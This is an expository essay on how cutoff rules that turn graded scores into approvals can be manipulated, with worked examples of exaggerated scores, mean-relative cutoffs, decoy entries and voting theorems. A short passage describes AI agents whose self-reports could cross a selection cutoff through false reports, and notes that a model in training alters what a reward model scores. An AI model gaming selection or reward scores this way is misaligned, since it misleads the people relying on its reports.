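# How cutoff rules that turn scores into approvals can be manipulated

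## From graded scores to yes or no decisions

A cutoff rule turns graded scores into a yes or no decision. Funding agencies use cutoff rules when they fund every proposal that scores high enough, and examination boards use them when they pass every student who reaches a set mark. The grades matter only through the decision, so anyone who cares about the decision has a reason to think about which grades will produce it. Economists and political theorists study this problem in social choice theory, which examines how a group can turn its members' judgments into one decision.

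A *score* is a number on a graded scale, and an *evaluator* is the person or system that assigns it. A *candidate* is whatever receives the score, such as a proposal, a job applicant, or a language model's answer to a question. The *cutoff* is the value a score must reach for the candidate to pass. Many authors call it a threshold.

### Two orders of work

Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the cutoff is 6. The organizers can combine the scores and apply the cutoff in either order. Under *average-then-cut*, they average the scores first and get (7 + 7 + 3) / 3 = 5.67, which is below 6, so the proposal fails. Under *cut-then-count*, they first turn each score into a yes if it reaches the cutoff and a no if it doesn't. The proposal gets two yes votes and one no, so it passes by majority.

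Cut-then-count also needs a *quota*, the number or share of yes votes required for acceptance. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) treats simple majority as the special case in which the quota for n voters is (n + 1) / 2, rounded up. With three reviewers, the quota is two. A panel that required unanimity would set the quota at three and reject the proposal.

The two orders can disagree because they use the *margins*, meaning how far each score is above or below the cutoff, differently. Here the margins are +1, +1 and −3. Average-then-cut adds them and accepts the proposal if the total is zero or more, so it rejects this one, whose total is −1. Cut-then-count considers only how many margins are zero or above, which here is two of the three. Averaging can also be more lenient. Scores of 10, 5 and 5 average 6.67 and pass, although only one reviewer in three votes yes.

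Applying a cutoff to each score separately discards information, since a 6 and a 10 both become a yes. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) shows that in pass-or-fail grading, multiplying every underlying score's distance from the pass mark by the same positive factor leaves every verdict unchanged. Adding a third grade, with a second fixed cutoff, removes this freedom to rescale the scores, at least under the paper's assumption that the underlying scores follow a joint normal distribution.

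Both orders appear in current work on collective decisions. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how a society might decide which options it consents to, from medical treatments to the responses of AI systems. In their model, each voter assigns a value to every candidate and approves those whose value reaches her personal cutoff. One of their rules accepts every candidate approved by at least a fixed share of voters, which is cut-then-count with a personal cutoff for each voter. They also test a baseline that compares a candidate's average value with the voters' average cutoff, a form of average-then-cut.

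In one dataset used by Dong and colleagues, annotators ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical prompt in each of 319 cases and could flag responses as unacceptable. The two rules can be compared on a standard that gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size. With four responses, a group can block one if it makes up more than a quarter of the annotators and all its members reject that response and rank it last. The majority count accepted at least one response that a minority was entitled to block in 50 cases, while averaging did so in 12. This fits the running example, where cut-then-count approves despite one reviewer's 3. But the comparison covers only fairness to minorities, not manipulation, because Dong and colleagues assume that everyone reports truthfully.

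### Fixed and mean-relative cutoffs

The 6 in the example is a *fixed cutoff*, meaning one that is set in advance and does not depend on the scores. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one from AI research. The method scores a language model's writing against a reference text, but the creativity test it follows allows only pass or fail, so the researchers needed a cutoff. They tried different values and chose −2 because it gave the best similarity between rankings, which means they chose even this fixed cutoff by looking at results. A text that scores −2 is slightly worse than the reference, on average over two trials. The researchers thought this was fair because the reference texts are generally well above the minimum standard.

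A *mean-relative cutoff* is the average score of the candidates being compared. Against two rivals that average 5 and 4, the proposal with an average of 5.67 passes, because the cutoff is 4.89. Against rivals at 8 and 7, the cutoff rises to 6.89 and the same proposal fails, even though its own marks haven't changed. Researchers use such cutoffs for convenience. *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction* (2024), a study of skills in introductory programming, uses a statistic that is defined only for yes-or-no data, so it codes each exam score as 1 if it is above the mean and 0 otherwise. It then repeats the analysis with other cutoffs, including the median, to make it more robust.

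Cutting at the mean also has a principled justification. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2014) imagine ten teachers who must sort three students into a higher and a lower group. No teacher puts all three students in the same group. The first and second students each get seven votes for the higher group, and the third gets six. A majority vote therefore puts all three in the higher group and fails to divide them. Duddy and colleagues propose using each student's number of votes as a score and cutting at the average, 6.67, which puts the third student in the lower group. They prove that a cut at the mean keeps the differences within the groups as small as possible, provided that nobody in the lower group outscores anybody in the higher one.

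Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, examine the version for rankings, in which a candidate gains a point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate and loses one each time a voter ranks it below. In their example, three voters rank five candidates, and the scores are 12, 6, −6, −6 and −6. The average score is always zero, so the rule approves the two candidates with positive scores, even though every voter prefers the first to the second. This is reasonable if the aim is to separate good candidates from bad ones, but it would be a strange way to award a single prize.

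Under a mean-relative cutoff, the verdict on each candidate depends on the rest of the field, a drawback that Duddy and colleagues acknowledge in their own rule. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, include independence among four conditions: voters count equally, candidates that every voter values equally get the same verdict, an extra approval never hurts, and the verdict on a candidate is independent of the others. Only cut-then-count with a set quota satisfies all four. The independence condition is stronger than its name suggests, because it lets the verdict on a candidate depend only on which voters approve it. It therefore rules out average-then-cut as well, even when the cutoff is fixed and rival candidates don't affect the verdict.

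### Three ways in

There are three ways to manipulate a cutoff rule. An evaluator can misreport her scores. The party being scored can change what the evaluators see about it. Someone with power over the procedure can change the set of candidates or the cutoff.

The evaluator's route has by far the longest history in social choice theory, where voters act and candidates are passive. In many modern settings, candidates act too. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers AI agents whose own reports determine whether they rank among a set number of top scorers. It examines controlled cases in which an agent's reference report fell below the cutoff but another permitted report would have crossed it. When the payoff depended only on selection, the report with the highest payoff crossed the cutoff in 100% of these cases, which is unsurprising because nothing penalized a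 false report. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities reduced the figure to 28%. Both figures are calculations of which report would have the highest payoff, not observations of what agents did.

Letting a group choose the cutoff can guard against one person's bias, but the group's members can misreport their opinions about where it should be. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) recommends setting the thresholds by pooling the views of those involved, or of their representatives or appointed experts. It adds that the pooling method must itself resist manipulation, because nobody can observe another person's true judgment.

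Developers train a *reward model* on human judgments to score another model's responses, then train that other model to earn high scores. This process raises the same question, because the people who supply the judgments can misreport them, the model in training changes the responses that the reward model scores, and the developers choose the cutoff or the responses to compare.

### What counts as manipulation

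Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, defines a voter as manipulating a system if she misrepresents her preferences and thereby secures a result she prefers to the one her honest ballot would have produced. Similarly, an evaluator manipulates a cutoff rule if she reports something other than her honest score and gets a decision she prefers to the one her honest score would have produced. A rule is *strategyproof* if no evaluator can ever do this, whatever the others report. This is a strict standard, because a rule counts as manipulable if one evaluator could gain under even a single possible set of scores, however rarely that set occurs.

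It also depends on what the evaluator wants. A *partisan* evaluator, who may be a friend or competitor of the applicant, wants a given outcome regardless of how good the proposal is. Another evaluator only wants the group to accept the proposal if it is good and reject it if it is not. She too may depart from her honest score, for instance to offset a colleague she thinks is too harsh. But seeing her colleagues' scores might change her mind about the proposal, whereas a partisan would only use them to choose the score most likely to get the outcome she wants.

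Expert panels often hope for members of this second sort. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) studies a closely related problem, in which each member assigns a probability to a claim, such as 90%, and the group must either believe or disbelieve it. Evidence and error matter in that problem in a way they do not for a partisan.

Some papers on grading assume instead that the evaluator wants the final grade to be as close as possible to her own opinion. Strategyproofness then means that she can't lower a final grade that is above her opinion, or raise one that is below it, by changing her report. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) extends this requirement to voters who weren't asked to grade the candidate. An evaluator who cares only about acceptance or rejection cares only which side of the cutoff the final grade falls on, so results about closeness don't automatically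 apply to her.

### Gibbard's theorem and the case of two outcomes

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the central result about strategyproof rules. For any rule that picks one outcome from voters' rankings without using chance, at least one of these is true: some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, one voter is a dictator who always gets her first choice, or the rule never allows more than two outcomes. Gibbard's original 1973 theorem covers ballots of any form, including grades. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, some voter will have no ballot that is best for her whatever the others do.

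Adding a lottery helps little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategyproof rule that combines ranked ballots with a lottery amounts to a random choice among rules that give a single voter all the influence and rules that limit the outcome to two options fixed beforehand. He considered such mixtures grossly defective as a way for a community to decide.

Decisions with two outcomes are an exception because the only alternative to a voter's favorite is the outcome she wants to avoid. With three options, a voter whose favorite cannot win may do better by backing her second choice to keep out her third. Suppose acceptance requires at least two yes votes from three reviewers, and one reviewer wants acceptance. Her vote decides the outcome if exactly one of her colleagues votes yes, and otherwise changes nothing. Voting yes is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better, so she need not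 guess how the others will vote.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that the strategyproof rules for two options that treat all voters alike are exactly the quota rules, as restated in *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024). *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (2020) extends his result to voters who may be indifferent, by applying a further quota wherever an earlier one leaves the choice undecided.

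A panel with many proposals can use the exception only if it can treat each proposal as a separate vote. A fixed cutoff allows this as long as a reviewer's preference about one proposal doesn't depend on which others are approved. A cutoff set relative to the mean score doesn't allow it, because one proposal's scores can move the cutoff for all of them, and the panel is then choosing which set of proposals to approve.

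Having only two outcomes makes strategyproofness possible but doesn't guarantee it, even for a single proposal. Moulin's voters state which outcome they want, while a reviewer states a number. His result therefore applies to cut-then-count only if each reviewer wants acceptance exactly when her honest score reaches the cutoff. A partisan who honestly rates a competitor's proposal at 7 can still report a 5 to vote against it. Average-then-cut also produces a yes or no, but under this rule even a reviewer whose wishes match her honest score can gain by exaggerating it.

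## Fixed cutoffs: averaging first or cutting first

Three reviewers honestly score a proposal 7, 7 and 3. The average is 5.67, just short of the cutoff of 6. Either of the two supporters could get the proposal approved by reporting 10 instead of 7, which would raise the average to (10 + 7 + 3) / 3 = 6.67. An 8 would also be enough, since the proposal needs a total of 18 and the other two scores add up to 10. But she would need to know her colleagues' scores to settle on 8, whereas 10 is a safe choice even if she knows nothing about them.

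The same is true of any panel. Suppose n reviewers score a proposal from 0 to M, and it passes if their average is at least t, which means their scores must total at least n × t. If one reviewer reports r and the others' scores total S, the proposal passes when S + r is at least n × t. Raising r can only help the proposal pass, so a partisan who wants acceptance never does worse by reporting M, whatever the others do. For the same reason, one who wants rejection never does worse by reporting 0. Game theorists call such a choice a *dominant strategy*.

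This applies even to a reviewer with no connection to the applicant, if she wants the panel to fund everything she honestly scores at 6 or above. A reviewer who only wants good proposals to pass is the exception. She has a reason not to exaggerate her score, because doing so can override a colleague's warning that she would have wanted to heed.

### How exaggeration turns an average into a quota

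The other reviewers can exaggerate too, and the verdict flips each time one of them does.

| Step | Scores | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7, 7, 3 | 5.67 | Fails |
| One supporter goes to 10 | 10, 7, 3 | 6.67 | Passes |
| The opponent goes to 0 | 10, 7, 0 | 5.67 | Fails |
| The other supporter goes to 10 | 10, 10, 0 | 6.67 | Passes |

The process stops there because no reviewer can exaggerate any further. In the third row, the proposal fails even though two of the three reviewers want it, because one of those two is still reporting honestly. When only some reviewers exaggerate, the honest ones have less influence than the others.

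Once every reviewer reports either 0 or the maximum score M, the average depends only on how many want acceptance. If k of the n reviewers do, the average is k × M / n, which reaches the cutoff t when k / n is at least t / M. A cutoff of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 therefore works as a quota of 60%, so acceptance requires two reviewers out of three, three out of five, or six out of ten.

The organizers probably chose the 6 as a standard of quality, not as a quota. If they raise it to 9, a panel of three needs unanimity, and one hostile reviewer can block any proposal. If they lower it to 3, one enthusiast can get a proposal approved. The quota also depends on the bottom of the scale. On a scale from m to M, a cutoff of t sets a quota of (t − m) / (M − m), so a cutoff of 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 requires only 56%. With seven reviewers, a proposal then needs four supporters instead of the five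 it would need on a scale from 0 to 10.

Reviewers who care about the average itself, rather than a verdict, also end up exaggerating their scores. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, studies raters who each want the published average to be as close as possible to their own opinion. His example uses five critics' actual ratings of the film *Videodrome* on the review site Metacritic, which were 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.716. The critic at 0.88 could raise it to 0.74 by reporting 1. LeGrand calculates that if all five critics kept adjusting their ratings in response to each other, they would settle at 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.7. Only the critic whose honest rating was 0.7 would stay away from the ends of the scale, because the average would be where she wants it.

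LeGrand proves that raters like these always have such a resting point. There may be several, with different individual reports, but they all have the same average. At rest, everyone whose honest score is above the average reports the top of the scale, and everyone whose honest score is below it reports the bottom. If the settled average is a, the share of raters whose honest score is at least a must be at least a / M, because everyone else reports the bottom of the scale. So if a reaches the cutoff t, at least t / M of the raters honestly score the candidate at t or above. If a falls short of t, at most a / M of the raters have honest scores above a, so fewer than t / M honestly score the candidate at t or above. Either way, the verdict is the same as under a quota of t / M with honest voting. The three reviewers, for example, would again finish at 10, 10 and 0.

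### Truthful scores under cut-then-count

Cut-then-count removes the gain from exaggeration. Suppose a proposal needs q yes votes, and a reviewer wants the panel to accept it exactly when her honest score reaches the cutoff. Her report matters only when exactly q − 1 of her colleagues vote yes. In that case the proposal passes if and only if her report is at or above the cutoff, so her honest score gets her the verdict she wants. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, since her report changes nothing in any other case.

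If a panel converts each score to an approval or a rejection before combining them, any score on the same side of the cutoff as a reviewer's honest one has the same effect. She has no reason to inflate her score, but she also loses nothing by inflating it within that range. If the panel also uses the scores for something else, for example to rank the accepted proposals or divide money among them, she again has a reason to exaggerate.

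The argument also applies to a panel with many proposals if the reviewer judges them one by one. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, prove a much stronger result about this case. Their voters choose a subset from a list of objects, as when the fellows of a scientific society elect new fellows from a list of nominees. Under *voting by committees*, each object has its own set of winning coalitions, groups of voters whose support is enough to get it chosen. A winning coalition still wins if more voters join it.

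Barberà and colleagues show that these are the only strategyproof rules under which every subset is a possible result, if voters have *separable* preferences. A voter's preferences are separable if adding an object she considers good always improves a set and adding one she considers bad always makes it worse. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, the winning coalitions are defined by a quota for each object, as Arribillaga and Massó (2017) explain in *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability*. This is cut-then-count with a quota that can differ between proposals. A panel could require two votes out of three for a small grant and all three for a large one. A panel that wants all of these properties has to use quotas and cannot use the scores in a more sophisticated way.

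### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the reviewer's own standard is the official one. A lenient reviewer who thinks a 5 is good enough to fund will report a 6 for a proposal she believes is a 5. A strict reviewer whose own bar is 8 will report a 5 for a proposal she believes is a 7. The panel still gets a correct count of who wants the proposal funded, but it can no longer treat the scores as measurements of quality. Voters in Dong and colleagues' model apply their personal cutoffs openly, so each in effect votes yes or no. This removes the reason to misreport a score, but the organizers lose control of the standard.

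Limited places cause a more serious problem because they make proposals compete. Suppose the panel can fund only one of two proposals and picks the one with more yes votes, tossing a coin if they tie. One reviewer thinks the first proposal deserves a 9 and the second a 7, and both of her colleagues vote yes to both. If she reports those scores, the proposals tie at three votes each and the coin decides, but she can make her favorite win outright by giving the second proposal a 5, which counts as a no.

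LeGrand points out that such a reviewer never needs to approve one candidate while rejecting another she likes better, provided that a single candidate wins on approvals and she knows how everyone else will vote. She may still move her cutoff between approval and rejection. Strategyproof rules are harder to find when a panel has more than one place to fill. Massó and Barberà, in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, characterize the rules that are strategyproof when some subsets of candidates aren't feasible.

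The guarantee also fails when the reviewer cares about combinations. Arribillaga and Massó describe a member of a university department who is voting on new hires. She thinks two candidates are the best, but they work in similar areas, and a third good candidate works in a very different one. For the sake of diversity, she would rather hire the first and third than all three. Her preferences aren't separable, because the second candidate is good on his own but would make that pair worse. She should vote for him if the first candidate is going to fail and may want to vote against him if the other two are going to pass, so her best vote depends on what she expects from her colleagues. As Lackner and Skowron (2022) observe in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, approval ballots assume separable preferences. A voter can't use one to say that two candidates should never be elected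 together.

Arribillaga and Massó compare quotas by which preferences could ever let a voter gain by misreporting. With at least three voters, the most manipulable rules are those in which every quota is more than one vote and less than unanimity, which includes ordinary majority voting. The least manipulable are those in which each object needs either a single vote or all of them, because these extreme quotas give individual voters more power. For example, if one vote is enough to hire any candidate, a voter who most wants to hire everyone can do so alone and has no reason to misreport. But few panels would accept everything that one member likes, or reject everything that one member dislikes, just to reduce the number of preferences under which misreporting can help. The comparison also doesn't account for how common those preferences are.

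### The median

A panel can combine scores first and still keep the protection of cut-then-count if it uses the *median*, the middle score when the scores are in order, instead of the average. With an odd number of reviewers, applying the cutoff to the median gives the same verdict as cut-then-count with a majority quota. For example, the median of five scores is the third highest, so it reaches the cutoff exactly when at least three scores do. The median of 7, 7 and 3 is 7, so the proposal passes, just as it does with two yes votes out of three. More generally, requiring k yes votes is the same as applying the cutoff to the kth highest score, which is the lowest score when the panel requires unanimity.

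With an even number of reviewers, statisticians usually average the two middle scores, which brings back a small version of the original problem. Suppose four reviewers give 8, 6, 5 and 3 and the cutoff is 6. The two middle scores average 5.5, so the proposal fails. If the reviewer who gave 6 reports 8 instead, the middle scores become 8 and 5, which average 6.5, and the proposal passes. LeGrand lists several remedies, including picking one of the two middle scores at random.

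The median also protects against raters who want the final grade to be near their honest score. LeGrand proves this for an odd number of raters. A rater whose honest score is below the median can't change the median by scoring lower. She can change it only by scoring above it, which moves the result further from her honest score. The same holds in reverse for a rater above the median, and a rater whose honest score is the median already has the result she wants.

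Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, the best-known advocates of the median, based a voting method called majority judgment on it. Part of their case is a theorem about rules that turn a list of grades into one final grade, which Jennings (2010) restates in *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*. The theorem covers rules that treat all evaluators alike, return the common grade when everyone agrees, never lower the result when one grade rises, and always raise it when every grade rises. Balinski and Laraki prove that the only strategyproof rules of this kind are those that return the kth highest grade for some fixed k. The average meets all of these conditions but is not strategyproof.

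The theorem doesn't single out the median, but there is a simple argument for it. Suppose five evaluators give five different scores. If the highest score decides, all five could raise the result but only one could lower it. If the lowest score decides, the reverse is true. If the median decides, three could raise it and three could lower it. No other choice does as well against partisans when nobody knows which direction they will push. The median also has democratic appeal. If every evaluator prefers results closer to her own score, a majority prefers the median to any other grade, at least when the number of evaluators is odd.

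Jennings drops the requirement that the result must rise whenever every grade does, which allows more strategyproof rules. One is the *linear median*, which takes the median of the reviewers' scores and a set of evenly spaced fixed scores. For three reviewers on a scale from 0 to 10, the fixed scores are 3.33 and 6.67. If the reviewers give 7, 7 and 3, the median of all five scores is 6.67, the same as the average the reviewers reached by exaggerating.

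LeGrand arrives at the same rule by having a computer exaggerate everyone's scores for them and publishing the resulting average, so nobody gains by exaggerating her own score. If a panel applies its cutoff to the ordinary median, approval requires a majority of members to score the candidate at or above the cutoff, wherever the cutoff is. With the linear median, the required share rises with the cutoff, from 60% at a cutoff of 6 to 90% at a cutoff of 9.

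### What a count of yes votes loses

Both the median and the count discard information about how strongly evaluators feel. In LeGrand's example, three voters report 0 and two report 1. The median is 0, as if the two hadn't voted, while the average of 0.4 gives them some weight. A count treats a reviewer with mild doubts the same as one who has found a fatal flaw. A plain approval ballot conveys even less, because a missing approval may mean either opposition or indifference, as Lackner and Skowron note.

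Dong and colleagues provide some evidence of how this harms minorities. They applied their test of minority blocking power to other datasets besides the AI responses. The majority count accepted at least one candidate that a minority was entitled to block in 115 of 600 simulated elections, while averaging did so in 3. In 60 cases built from a survey about who should have priority for a donated kidney, the majority count did so in 37 and averaging in 27. Neither rule accepted such a candidate in 60 cases built from people's judgments about self-driving cars.

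These results favor averaging only if people report honestly. If evaluators exaggerate, the average also becomes a count and loses the information about intensity that gave it an advantage. A panel that expects exaggeration is therefore setting a quota with either method, but only cutting first makes the quota explicit.

The general loss of information can also be measured. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026) study the choice of a fixed-size committee from m candidates. Each voter assigns the candidates values that add up to one, but reports only which candidates reach each cutoff, and the cutoffs are the same for all voters. Their measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the best possible committee's total value to the total value of the committee the rule selects.

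With a single cutoff, distortion can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Suppose there are 100 candidates and the cutoff is 0.01. A candidate worth 0.01 to every voter and another worth 0.9 to every voter both receive unanimous approval, so a rule that uses only approvals may choose the first, even though the second is worth 90 times as much. A higher cutoff would separate these two, but it would also leave more candidates below it, where the rule cannot tell them apart.

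Adding cutoffs quickly lowers the bound on distortion. Latifian and colleagues design a rule whose distortion is at most 2 × (2m)^(1/c), where m is the number of candidates and c is the number of cutoffs. For 100 candidates, the bound is 400 with one cutoff, about 28 with two and just under 4 with eight. Another of their rules tosses a fair coin to decide whether to use the reports or pick a committee at random. This guards against the worst cases and limits distortion with one cutoff to 2√m, or 20 for 100 candidates. For small committees, they also prove that no rule can make distortion grow more slowly as candidates are added, whatever the cutoffs.

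These are worst-case bounds for a committee of fixed size, so they don't apply to a panel that can accept any number of proposals. They also apply only to honest reports. Adding cutoffs gives more information about how strongly voters feel, but it also gives them more room to exaggerate. The rule without the coin toss treats each report as the lowest value consistent with it and chooses the committee with the highest total, so a voter can help her favorite by placing it in a higher band than she thinks it deserves.

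### Approval shares, top scores and personal cutoffs

Dong and colleagues derive quotas without considering manipulation. They prove that only the approval-share rule, with its set quota, meets all four of their conditions, and the proof shows what each condition contributes. It uses a series of test elections. In the first, nobody approves any candidate. In the second, one voter approves every candidate, in the third, two voters do, and so on. x is the number of approving voters in the earliest election where the rule accepts some candidate.

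Since voters count equally and the verdict doesn't depend on other candidates, the rule must accept this candidate in every election where exactly x voters approve it. Extra approvals never hurt, so it also passes with more than x. With fewer it fails, as it did in the earlier test elections. The condition on equally valued candidates extends the same quota to everyone else. If the rule accepts nobody in any of the test elections, it never accepts anyone, which is equivalent to a quota that no candidate can reach.

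Barberà and colleagues derived quotas by requiring strategyproofness, and Dong and colleagues by requiring independence. The results differ only slightly, since the first allows a separate quota for each candidate and the second requires the same quota for all. The two requirements are related because a voter who can't affect one candidate through her vote on another has fewer ways to manipulate.

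Dong and colleagues leave the question of incentives to future work. For the approval-share rule, the proof for cut-then-count resolves it, provided that each voter wants exactly the candidates she approves and judges them separately. Their rules for protecting minorities also use rankings, which makes the question harder. Suppose four voters judge four options, and two of the voters approve everything. The third approves everything except option C, which she ranks last. The fourth ranks C third and rejects both C and the option below it. Two of the four voters can block an option they both reject if they agree that more than half of the options are better. The third and fourth voters agree that only two options are better than C, so C is not blocked. If the fourth voter pretends to rank C last, they agree on three, and C is blocked. No other result changes, so she gains by lying.

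Shortlists for prizes and jobs use another kind of cutoff. Lackner and Maly (2022), in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, study rules that produce shortlists of no fixed length. They require that no candidate gets in ahead of one with more approvals and that tied candidates get the same result. The only remaining choice is where to set the cutoff in the list of approval counts. The Baseball Hall of Fame sets it at 75% of the writers who vote. Lackner and Maly propose tying the cutoff to the highest count instead, so that a candidate gets in with more than, say, half as many approvals as the leader. This suits a prize because it keeps everyone close to the top, and it still produces a shortlist when voters approve very few candidates.

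Tying the cutoff to the leader's approvals, however, lets a voter help one candidate by withdrawing approval from another. Suppose a candidate needs more than half as many approvals as the leader. All ten voters approve the leader and five approve a second candidate, who just misses. If one voter who approves both withdraws her approval from the leader, the leader stays on the list with nine approvals, and the second candidate gets in too because five is more than half of nine. If the cutoff were fixed at more than half of the voters, her vote on the leader couldn't have helped the second candidate. Lackner and Maly also mention a cutoff at the candidates' average number of approvals, but they set it aside for shortlisting because they expect it to keep about half of the candidates.

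The averaging rule that Dong and colleagues test as a baseline compares the average score with the average of the evaluators' personal cutoffs, so each evaluator can misreport either her score or her cutoff. Suppose the three reviewers with scores of 7, 7 and 3 all have honest cutoffs of 6. The proposal fails because the average score, 5.67, is below 6. If one supporter keeps her score at 7 but claims a cutoff of 3, the average cutoff falls to 5 and the proposal passes. Lowering a cutoff by three points has the same effect as raising a score by three, because only the total difference between scores and cutoffs matters. Colleagues who have read the same proposal may also find a false cutoff harder to dispute than a false score, because a cutoff is a personal standard.

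If there is only one proposal and everyone exaggerates both their score and their cutoff, each supporter reports a score of 10 and a cutoff of 0, and each opponent does the opposite. The proposal then passes if supporters outnumber opponents, whatever their real standards are. With several proposals, a false cutoff is less precise because it applies to all of them. A reviewer who supports one proposal and opposes another can score them at opposite ends of the scale, but any cutoff low enough to help the first also helps the second. She has to choose her cutoff by guessing which of the two decisions will be closer.

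## Cutoffs set at the average of the field

Three reviewers score four proposals, whose average scores are 6, 5, 4 and 3. The mean of these averages is 4.5, so a mean-relative cutoff accepts the first two proposals. A fixed cutoff of 4.5 would accept the same two, but a reviewer can move the mean-relative cutoff by changing any one score.

Suppose one of three reviewers wants the second proposal to fail without changing her score for it. She adds 2 points to her score for the first proposal and 3 points each to her scores for the third and fourth. The proposals' averages become 6.67, 5, 5 and 4, and the mean rises to 5.17. The second proposal, still at 5, now fails, and so does the third, despite its extra points. If she had left her score for the first proposal alone, the mean would have been exactly 5, and both would have passed.

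### Why an evaluator's effects cancel out

Suppose there are m candidates and n evaluators, and every evaluator scores every candidate. A candidate's margin is its average score minus the mean of all the average scores. Both numbers average over the same evaluators, so the margin splits into one part for each of them:

margin of c = (1/n) × the sum, over all evaluators, of (her score for c − her own average score)

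An evaluator who gives 8, 6, 3 and 3 has an average of 5, so her effects on the four margins, before the division by n, are +3, +1, −2 and −2. These effects add up to zero whatever scores she gives, because differences from an average always cancel, so she can raise one candidate's margin only by lowering others.

If one candidate's average score rises by d, the mean across all m candidates rises by d/m. That candidate's margin over the mean therefore rises by d(1 − 1/m), and each rival's margin falls by d/m. With four candidates, a one-point rise in one candidate's average score raises that candidate's margin by 0.75 and lowers each rival's by 0.25.

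Attacking a candidate directly does more damage per point than helping its rivals. The reviewer in the example added 8 points to her scores for other proposals and lowered the second proposal's margin by 0.67. Lowering her score for that proposal by 3 points would have reduced its margin by 0.75. But raising the rivals' scores leaves no suspicious score on the proposal she is attacking. It also works for a reviewer who is barred from scoring that proposal because of a conflict of interest, and for one who has already given it a 0. Under a fixed cutoff, neither of them could reduce its margin any further.

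### Exaggeration becomes a guess

Under a fixed cutoff, a partisan can give the maximum score to every proposal she wants and 0 to the rest, without knowing anything about her colleagues. With a cutoff at the mean, this is still safe if she cares about only one proposal and gives it a 10 and everything else a 0.

If she wants several proposals to pass, supporting one reduces the help she can give the others. With four proposals and a scale from 0 to 10, giving one proposal a 10 and the rest 0 has an effect of +7.5 on that proposal, before dividing by n. If she gives 10s to two proposals, the effect on each is +5, and if she gives them to three, it is +2.5. Giving all four a 10 has no effect.

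A reviewer's best score is sometimes in the middle of the scale. Suppose she wants the first two of three proposals to pass, and her two colleagues each give the proposals 2, 4 and 6. If she reports 10, 10 and 0, the totals are 14, 18 and 12, the mean is 14.67, and the first proposal fails. If she reports 10, 6 and 0, the totals are 14, 14 and 12, the mean is 13.33, and the first two both pass. No combination of 0s and 10s would get both through. If her colleagues had swapped their scores for the first two proposals, she would have had to swap hers too, so no single ballot is best in both cases.

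This makes a mean-relative cutoff harder to manipulate than a fixed cutoff applied to average scores when reviewers don't know each other's scores. The protection is weak when reviewers discuss their scores or submit them one after another, because the last reviewer can then calculate exactly what score she needs to give.

### Decoy entries

Someone who doesn't score any proposals can still move the mean by choosing which ones enter. If two weak proposals that average 1 each join the original four, which averaged 6, 5, 4 and 3, the mean falls from 4.5 to 3.33, and the third proposal passes with its unchanged score of 4. The weak proposals are *decoys*, candidates entered only to change the outcome for others. When they are rejected, their sponsor loses only the effort of entering them.

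One decoy would have been enough for the third proposal, because it would have lowered the mean to 3.8. Three would have lowered the mean to 3 and got all four original proposals accepted. In general, if m candidates have a mean score of μ, a candidate whose score s is below μ needs at least m(μ − s)/(s − w) decoys, where w is the decoys' average score. If s is no higher than w, no number of decoys is enough. The number needed grows with the size of the field, so decoys work best in small competitions.

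Strong entries have the opposite effect. A newcomer with an average of 9 would raise the original mean to 5.4 and push out the second proposal. The second proposal would also fail if the organizers screened out the two lowest proposals before calculating the mean, which would raise it to 5.5. The decision about when to discard weak applications can therefore change who gets funded, even if nobody intends it to.

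### The trade against a fixed cutoff

The main advantage of a mean-relative cutoff is that uniform leniency or harshness doesn't affect it. If a reviewer adds 2 points to all her scores, her own average also rises by 2, so her effect on every margin stays the same. The table compares this with the earlier changes. The fixed cutoff is 4.5 throughout, and the verdicts cover only the four original proposals.

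| Change | Average scores | Mean | Accepted at the mean | Accepted at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 4.5 | First, second | First, second |
| One reviewer adds 2 to every score | 6.67, 5.67, 4.67, 3.67 | 5.17 | First, second | First, second, third |
| One reviewer adds 2, 3 and 3 to the first, third and fourth | 6.67, 5, 5, 4 | 5.17 | First | First, second, third |
| Two decoys with averages of 1 enter | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 3.33 | First, second, third | First, second |

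A reviewer who is generous to everyone can get more proposals approved under a fixed cutoff, but not under one set at the average. With a fixed cutoff, though, extra points for one proposal can never hurt another, and new entries don't affect the other proposals unless reviewers change their scores in response.

The correction for leniency works only if every reviewer scores every application. When organizers split a large pile of applications among reviewers, as many do, the applications that go to a lenient reviewer still have an advantage. Subtracting the mean also doesn't correct for differences in spread. A reviewer who gives 9, 7, 3 and 1 has four times as much effect on each application's margin as one who gives 6, 5.5, 4.5 and 4, even though both rank the applications identically and have the same average.

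When the cutoff is the average score, raising every score equally doesn't change who passes, so the results also don't show whether the field is strong or weak. Somebody always passes, because the highest score is never below the mean, and somebody always fails unless all the scores are equal. That suits a teacher dividing a class into two groups, but not a safety inspection, which may need to pass or fail everything it covers.

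### The mean rule for yes-or-no ballots

The *mean rule*, which Duddy and colleagues proposed for sorting students by their number of yes votes, uses the same idea. A student with exactly the average number is tied between the higher and lower groups. No evaluator may vote yes on every student or no on every student, and the result cannot put all the students in the same group.

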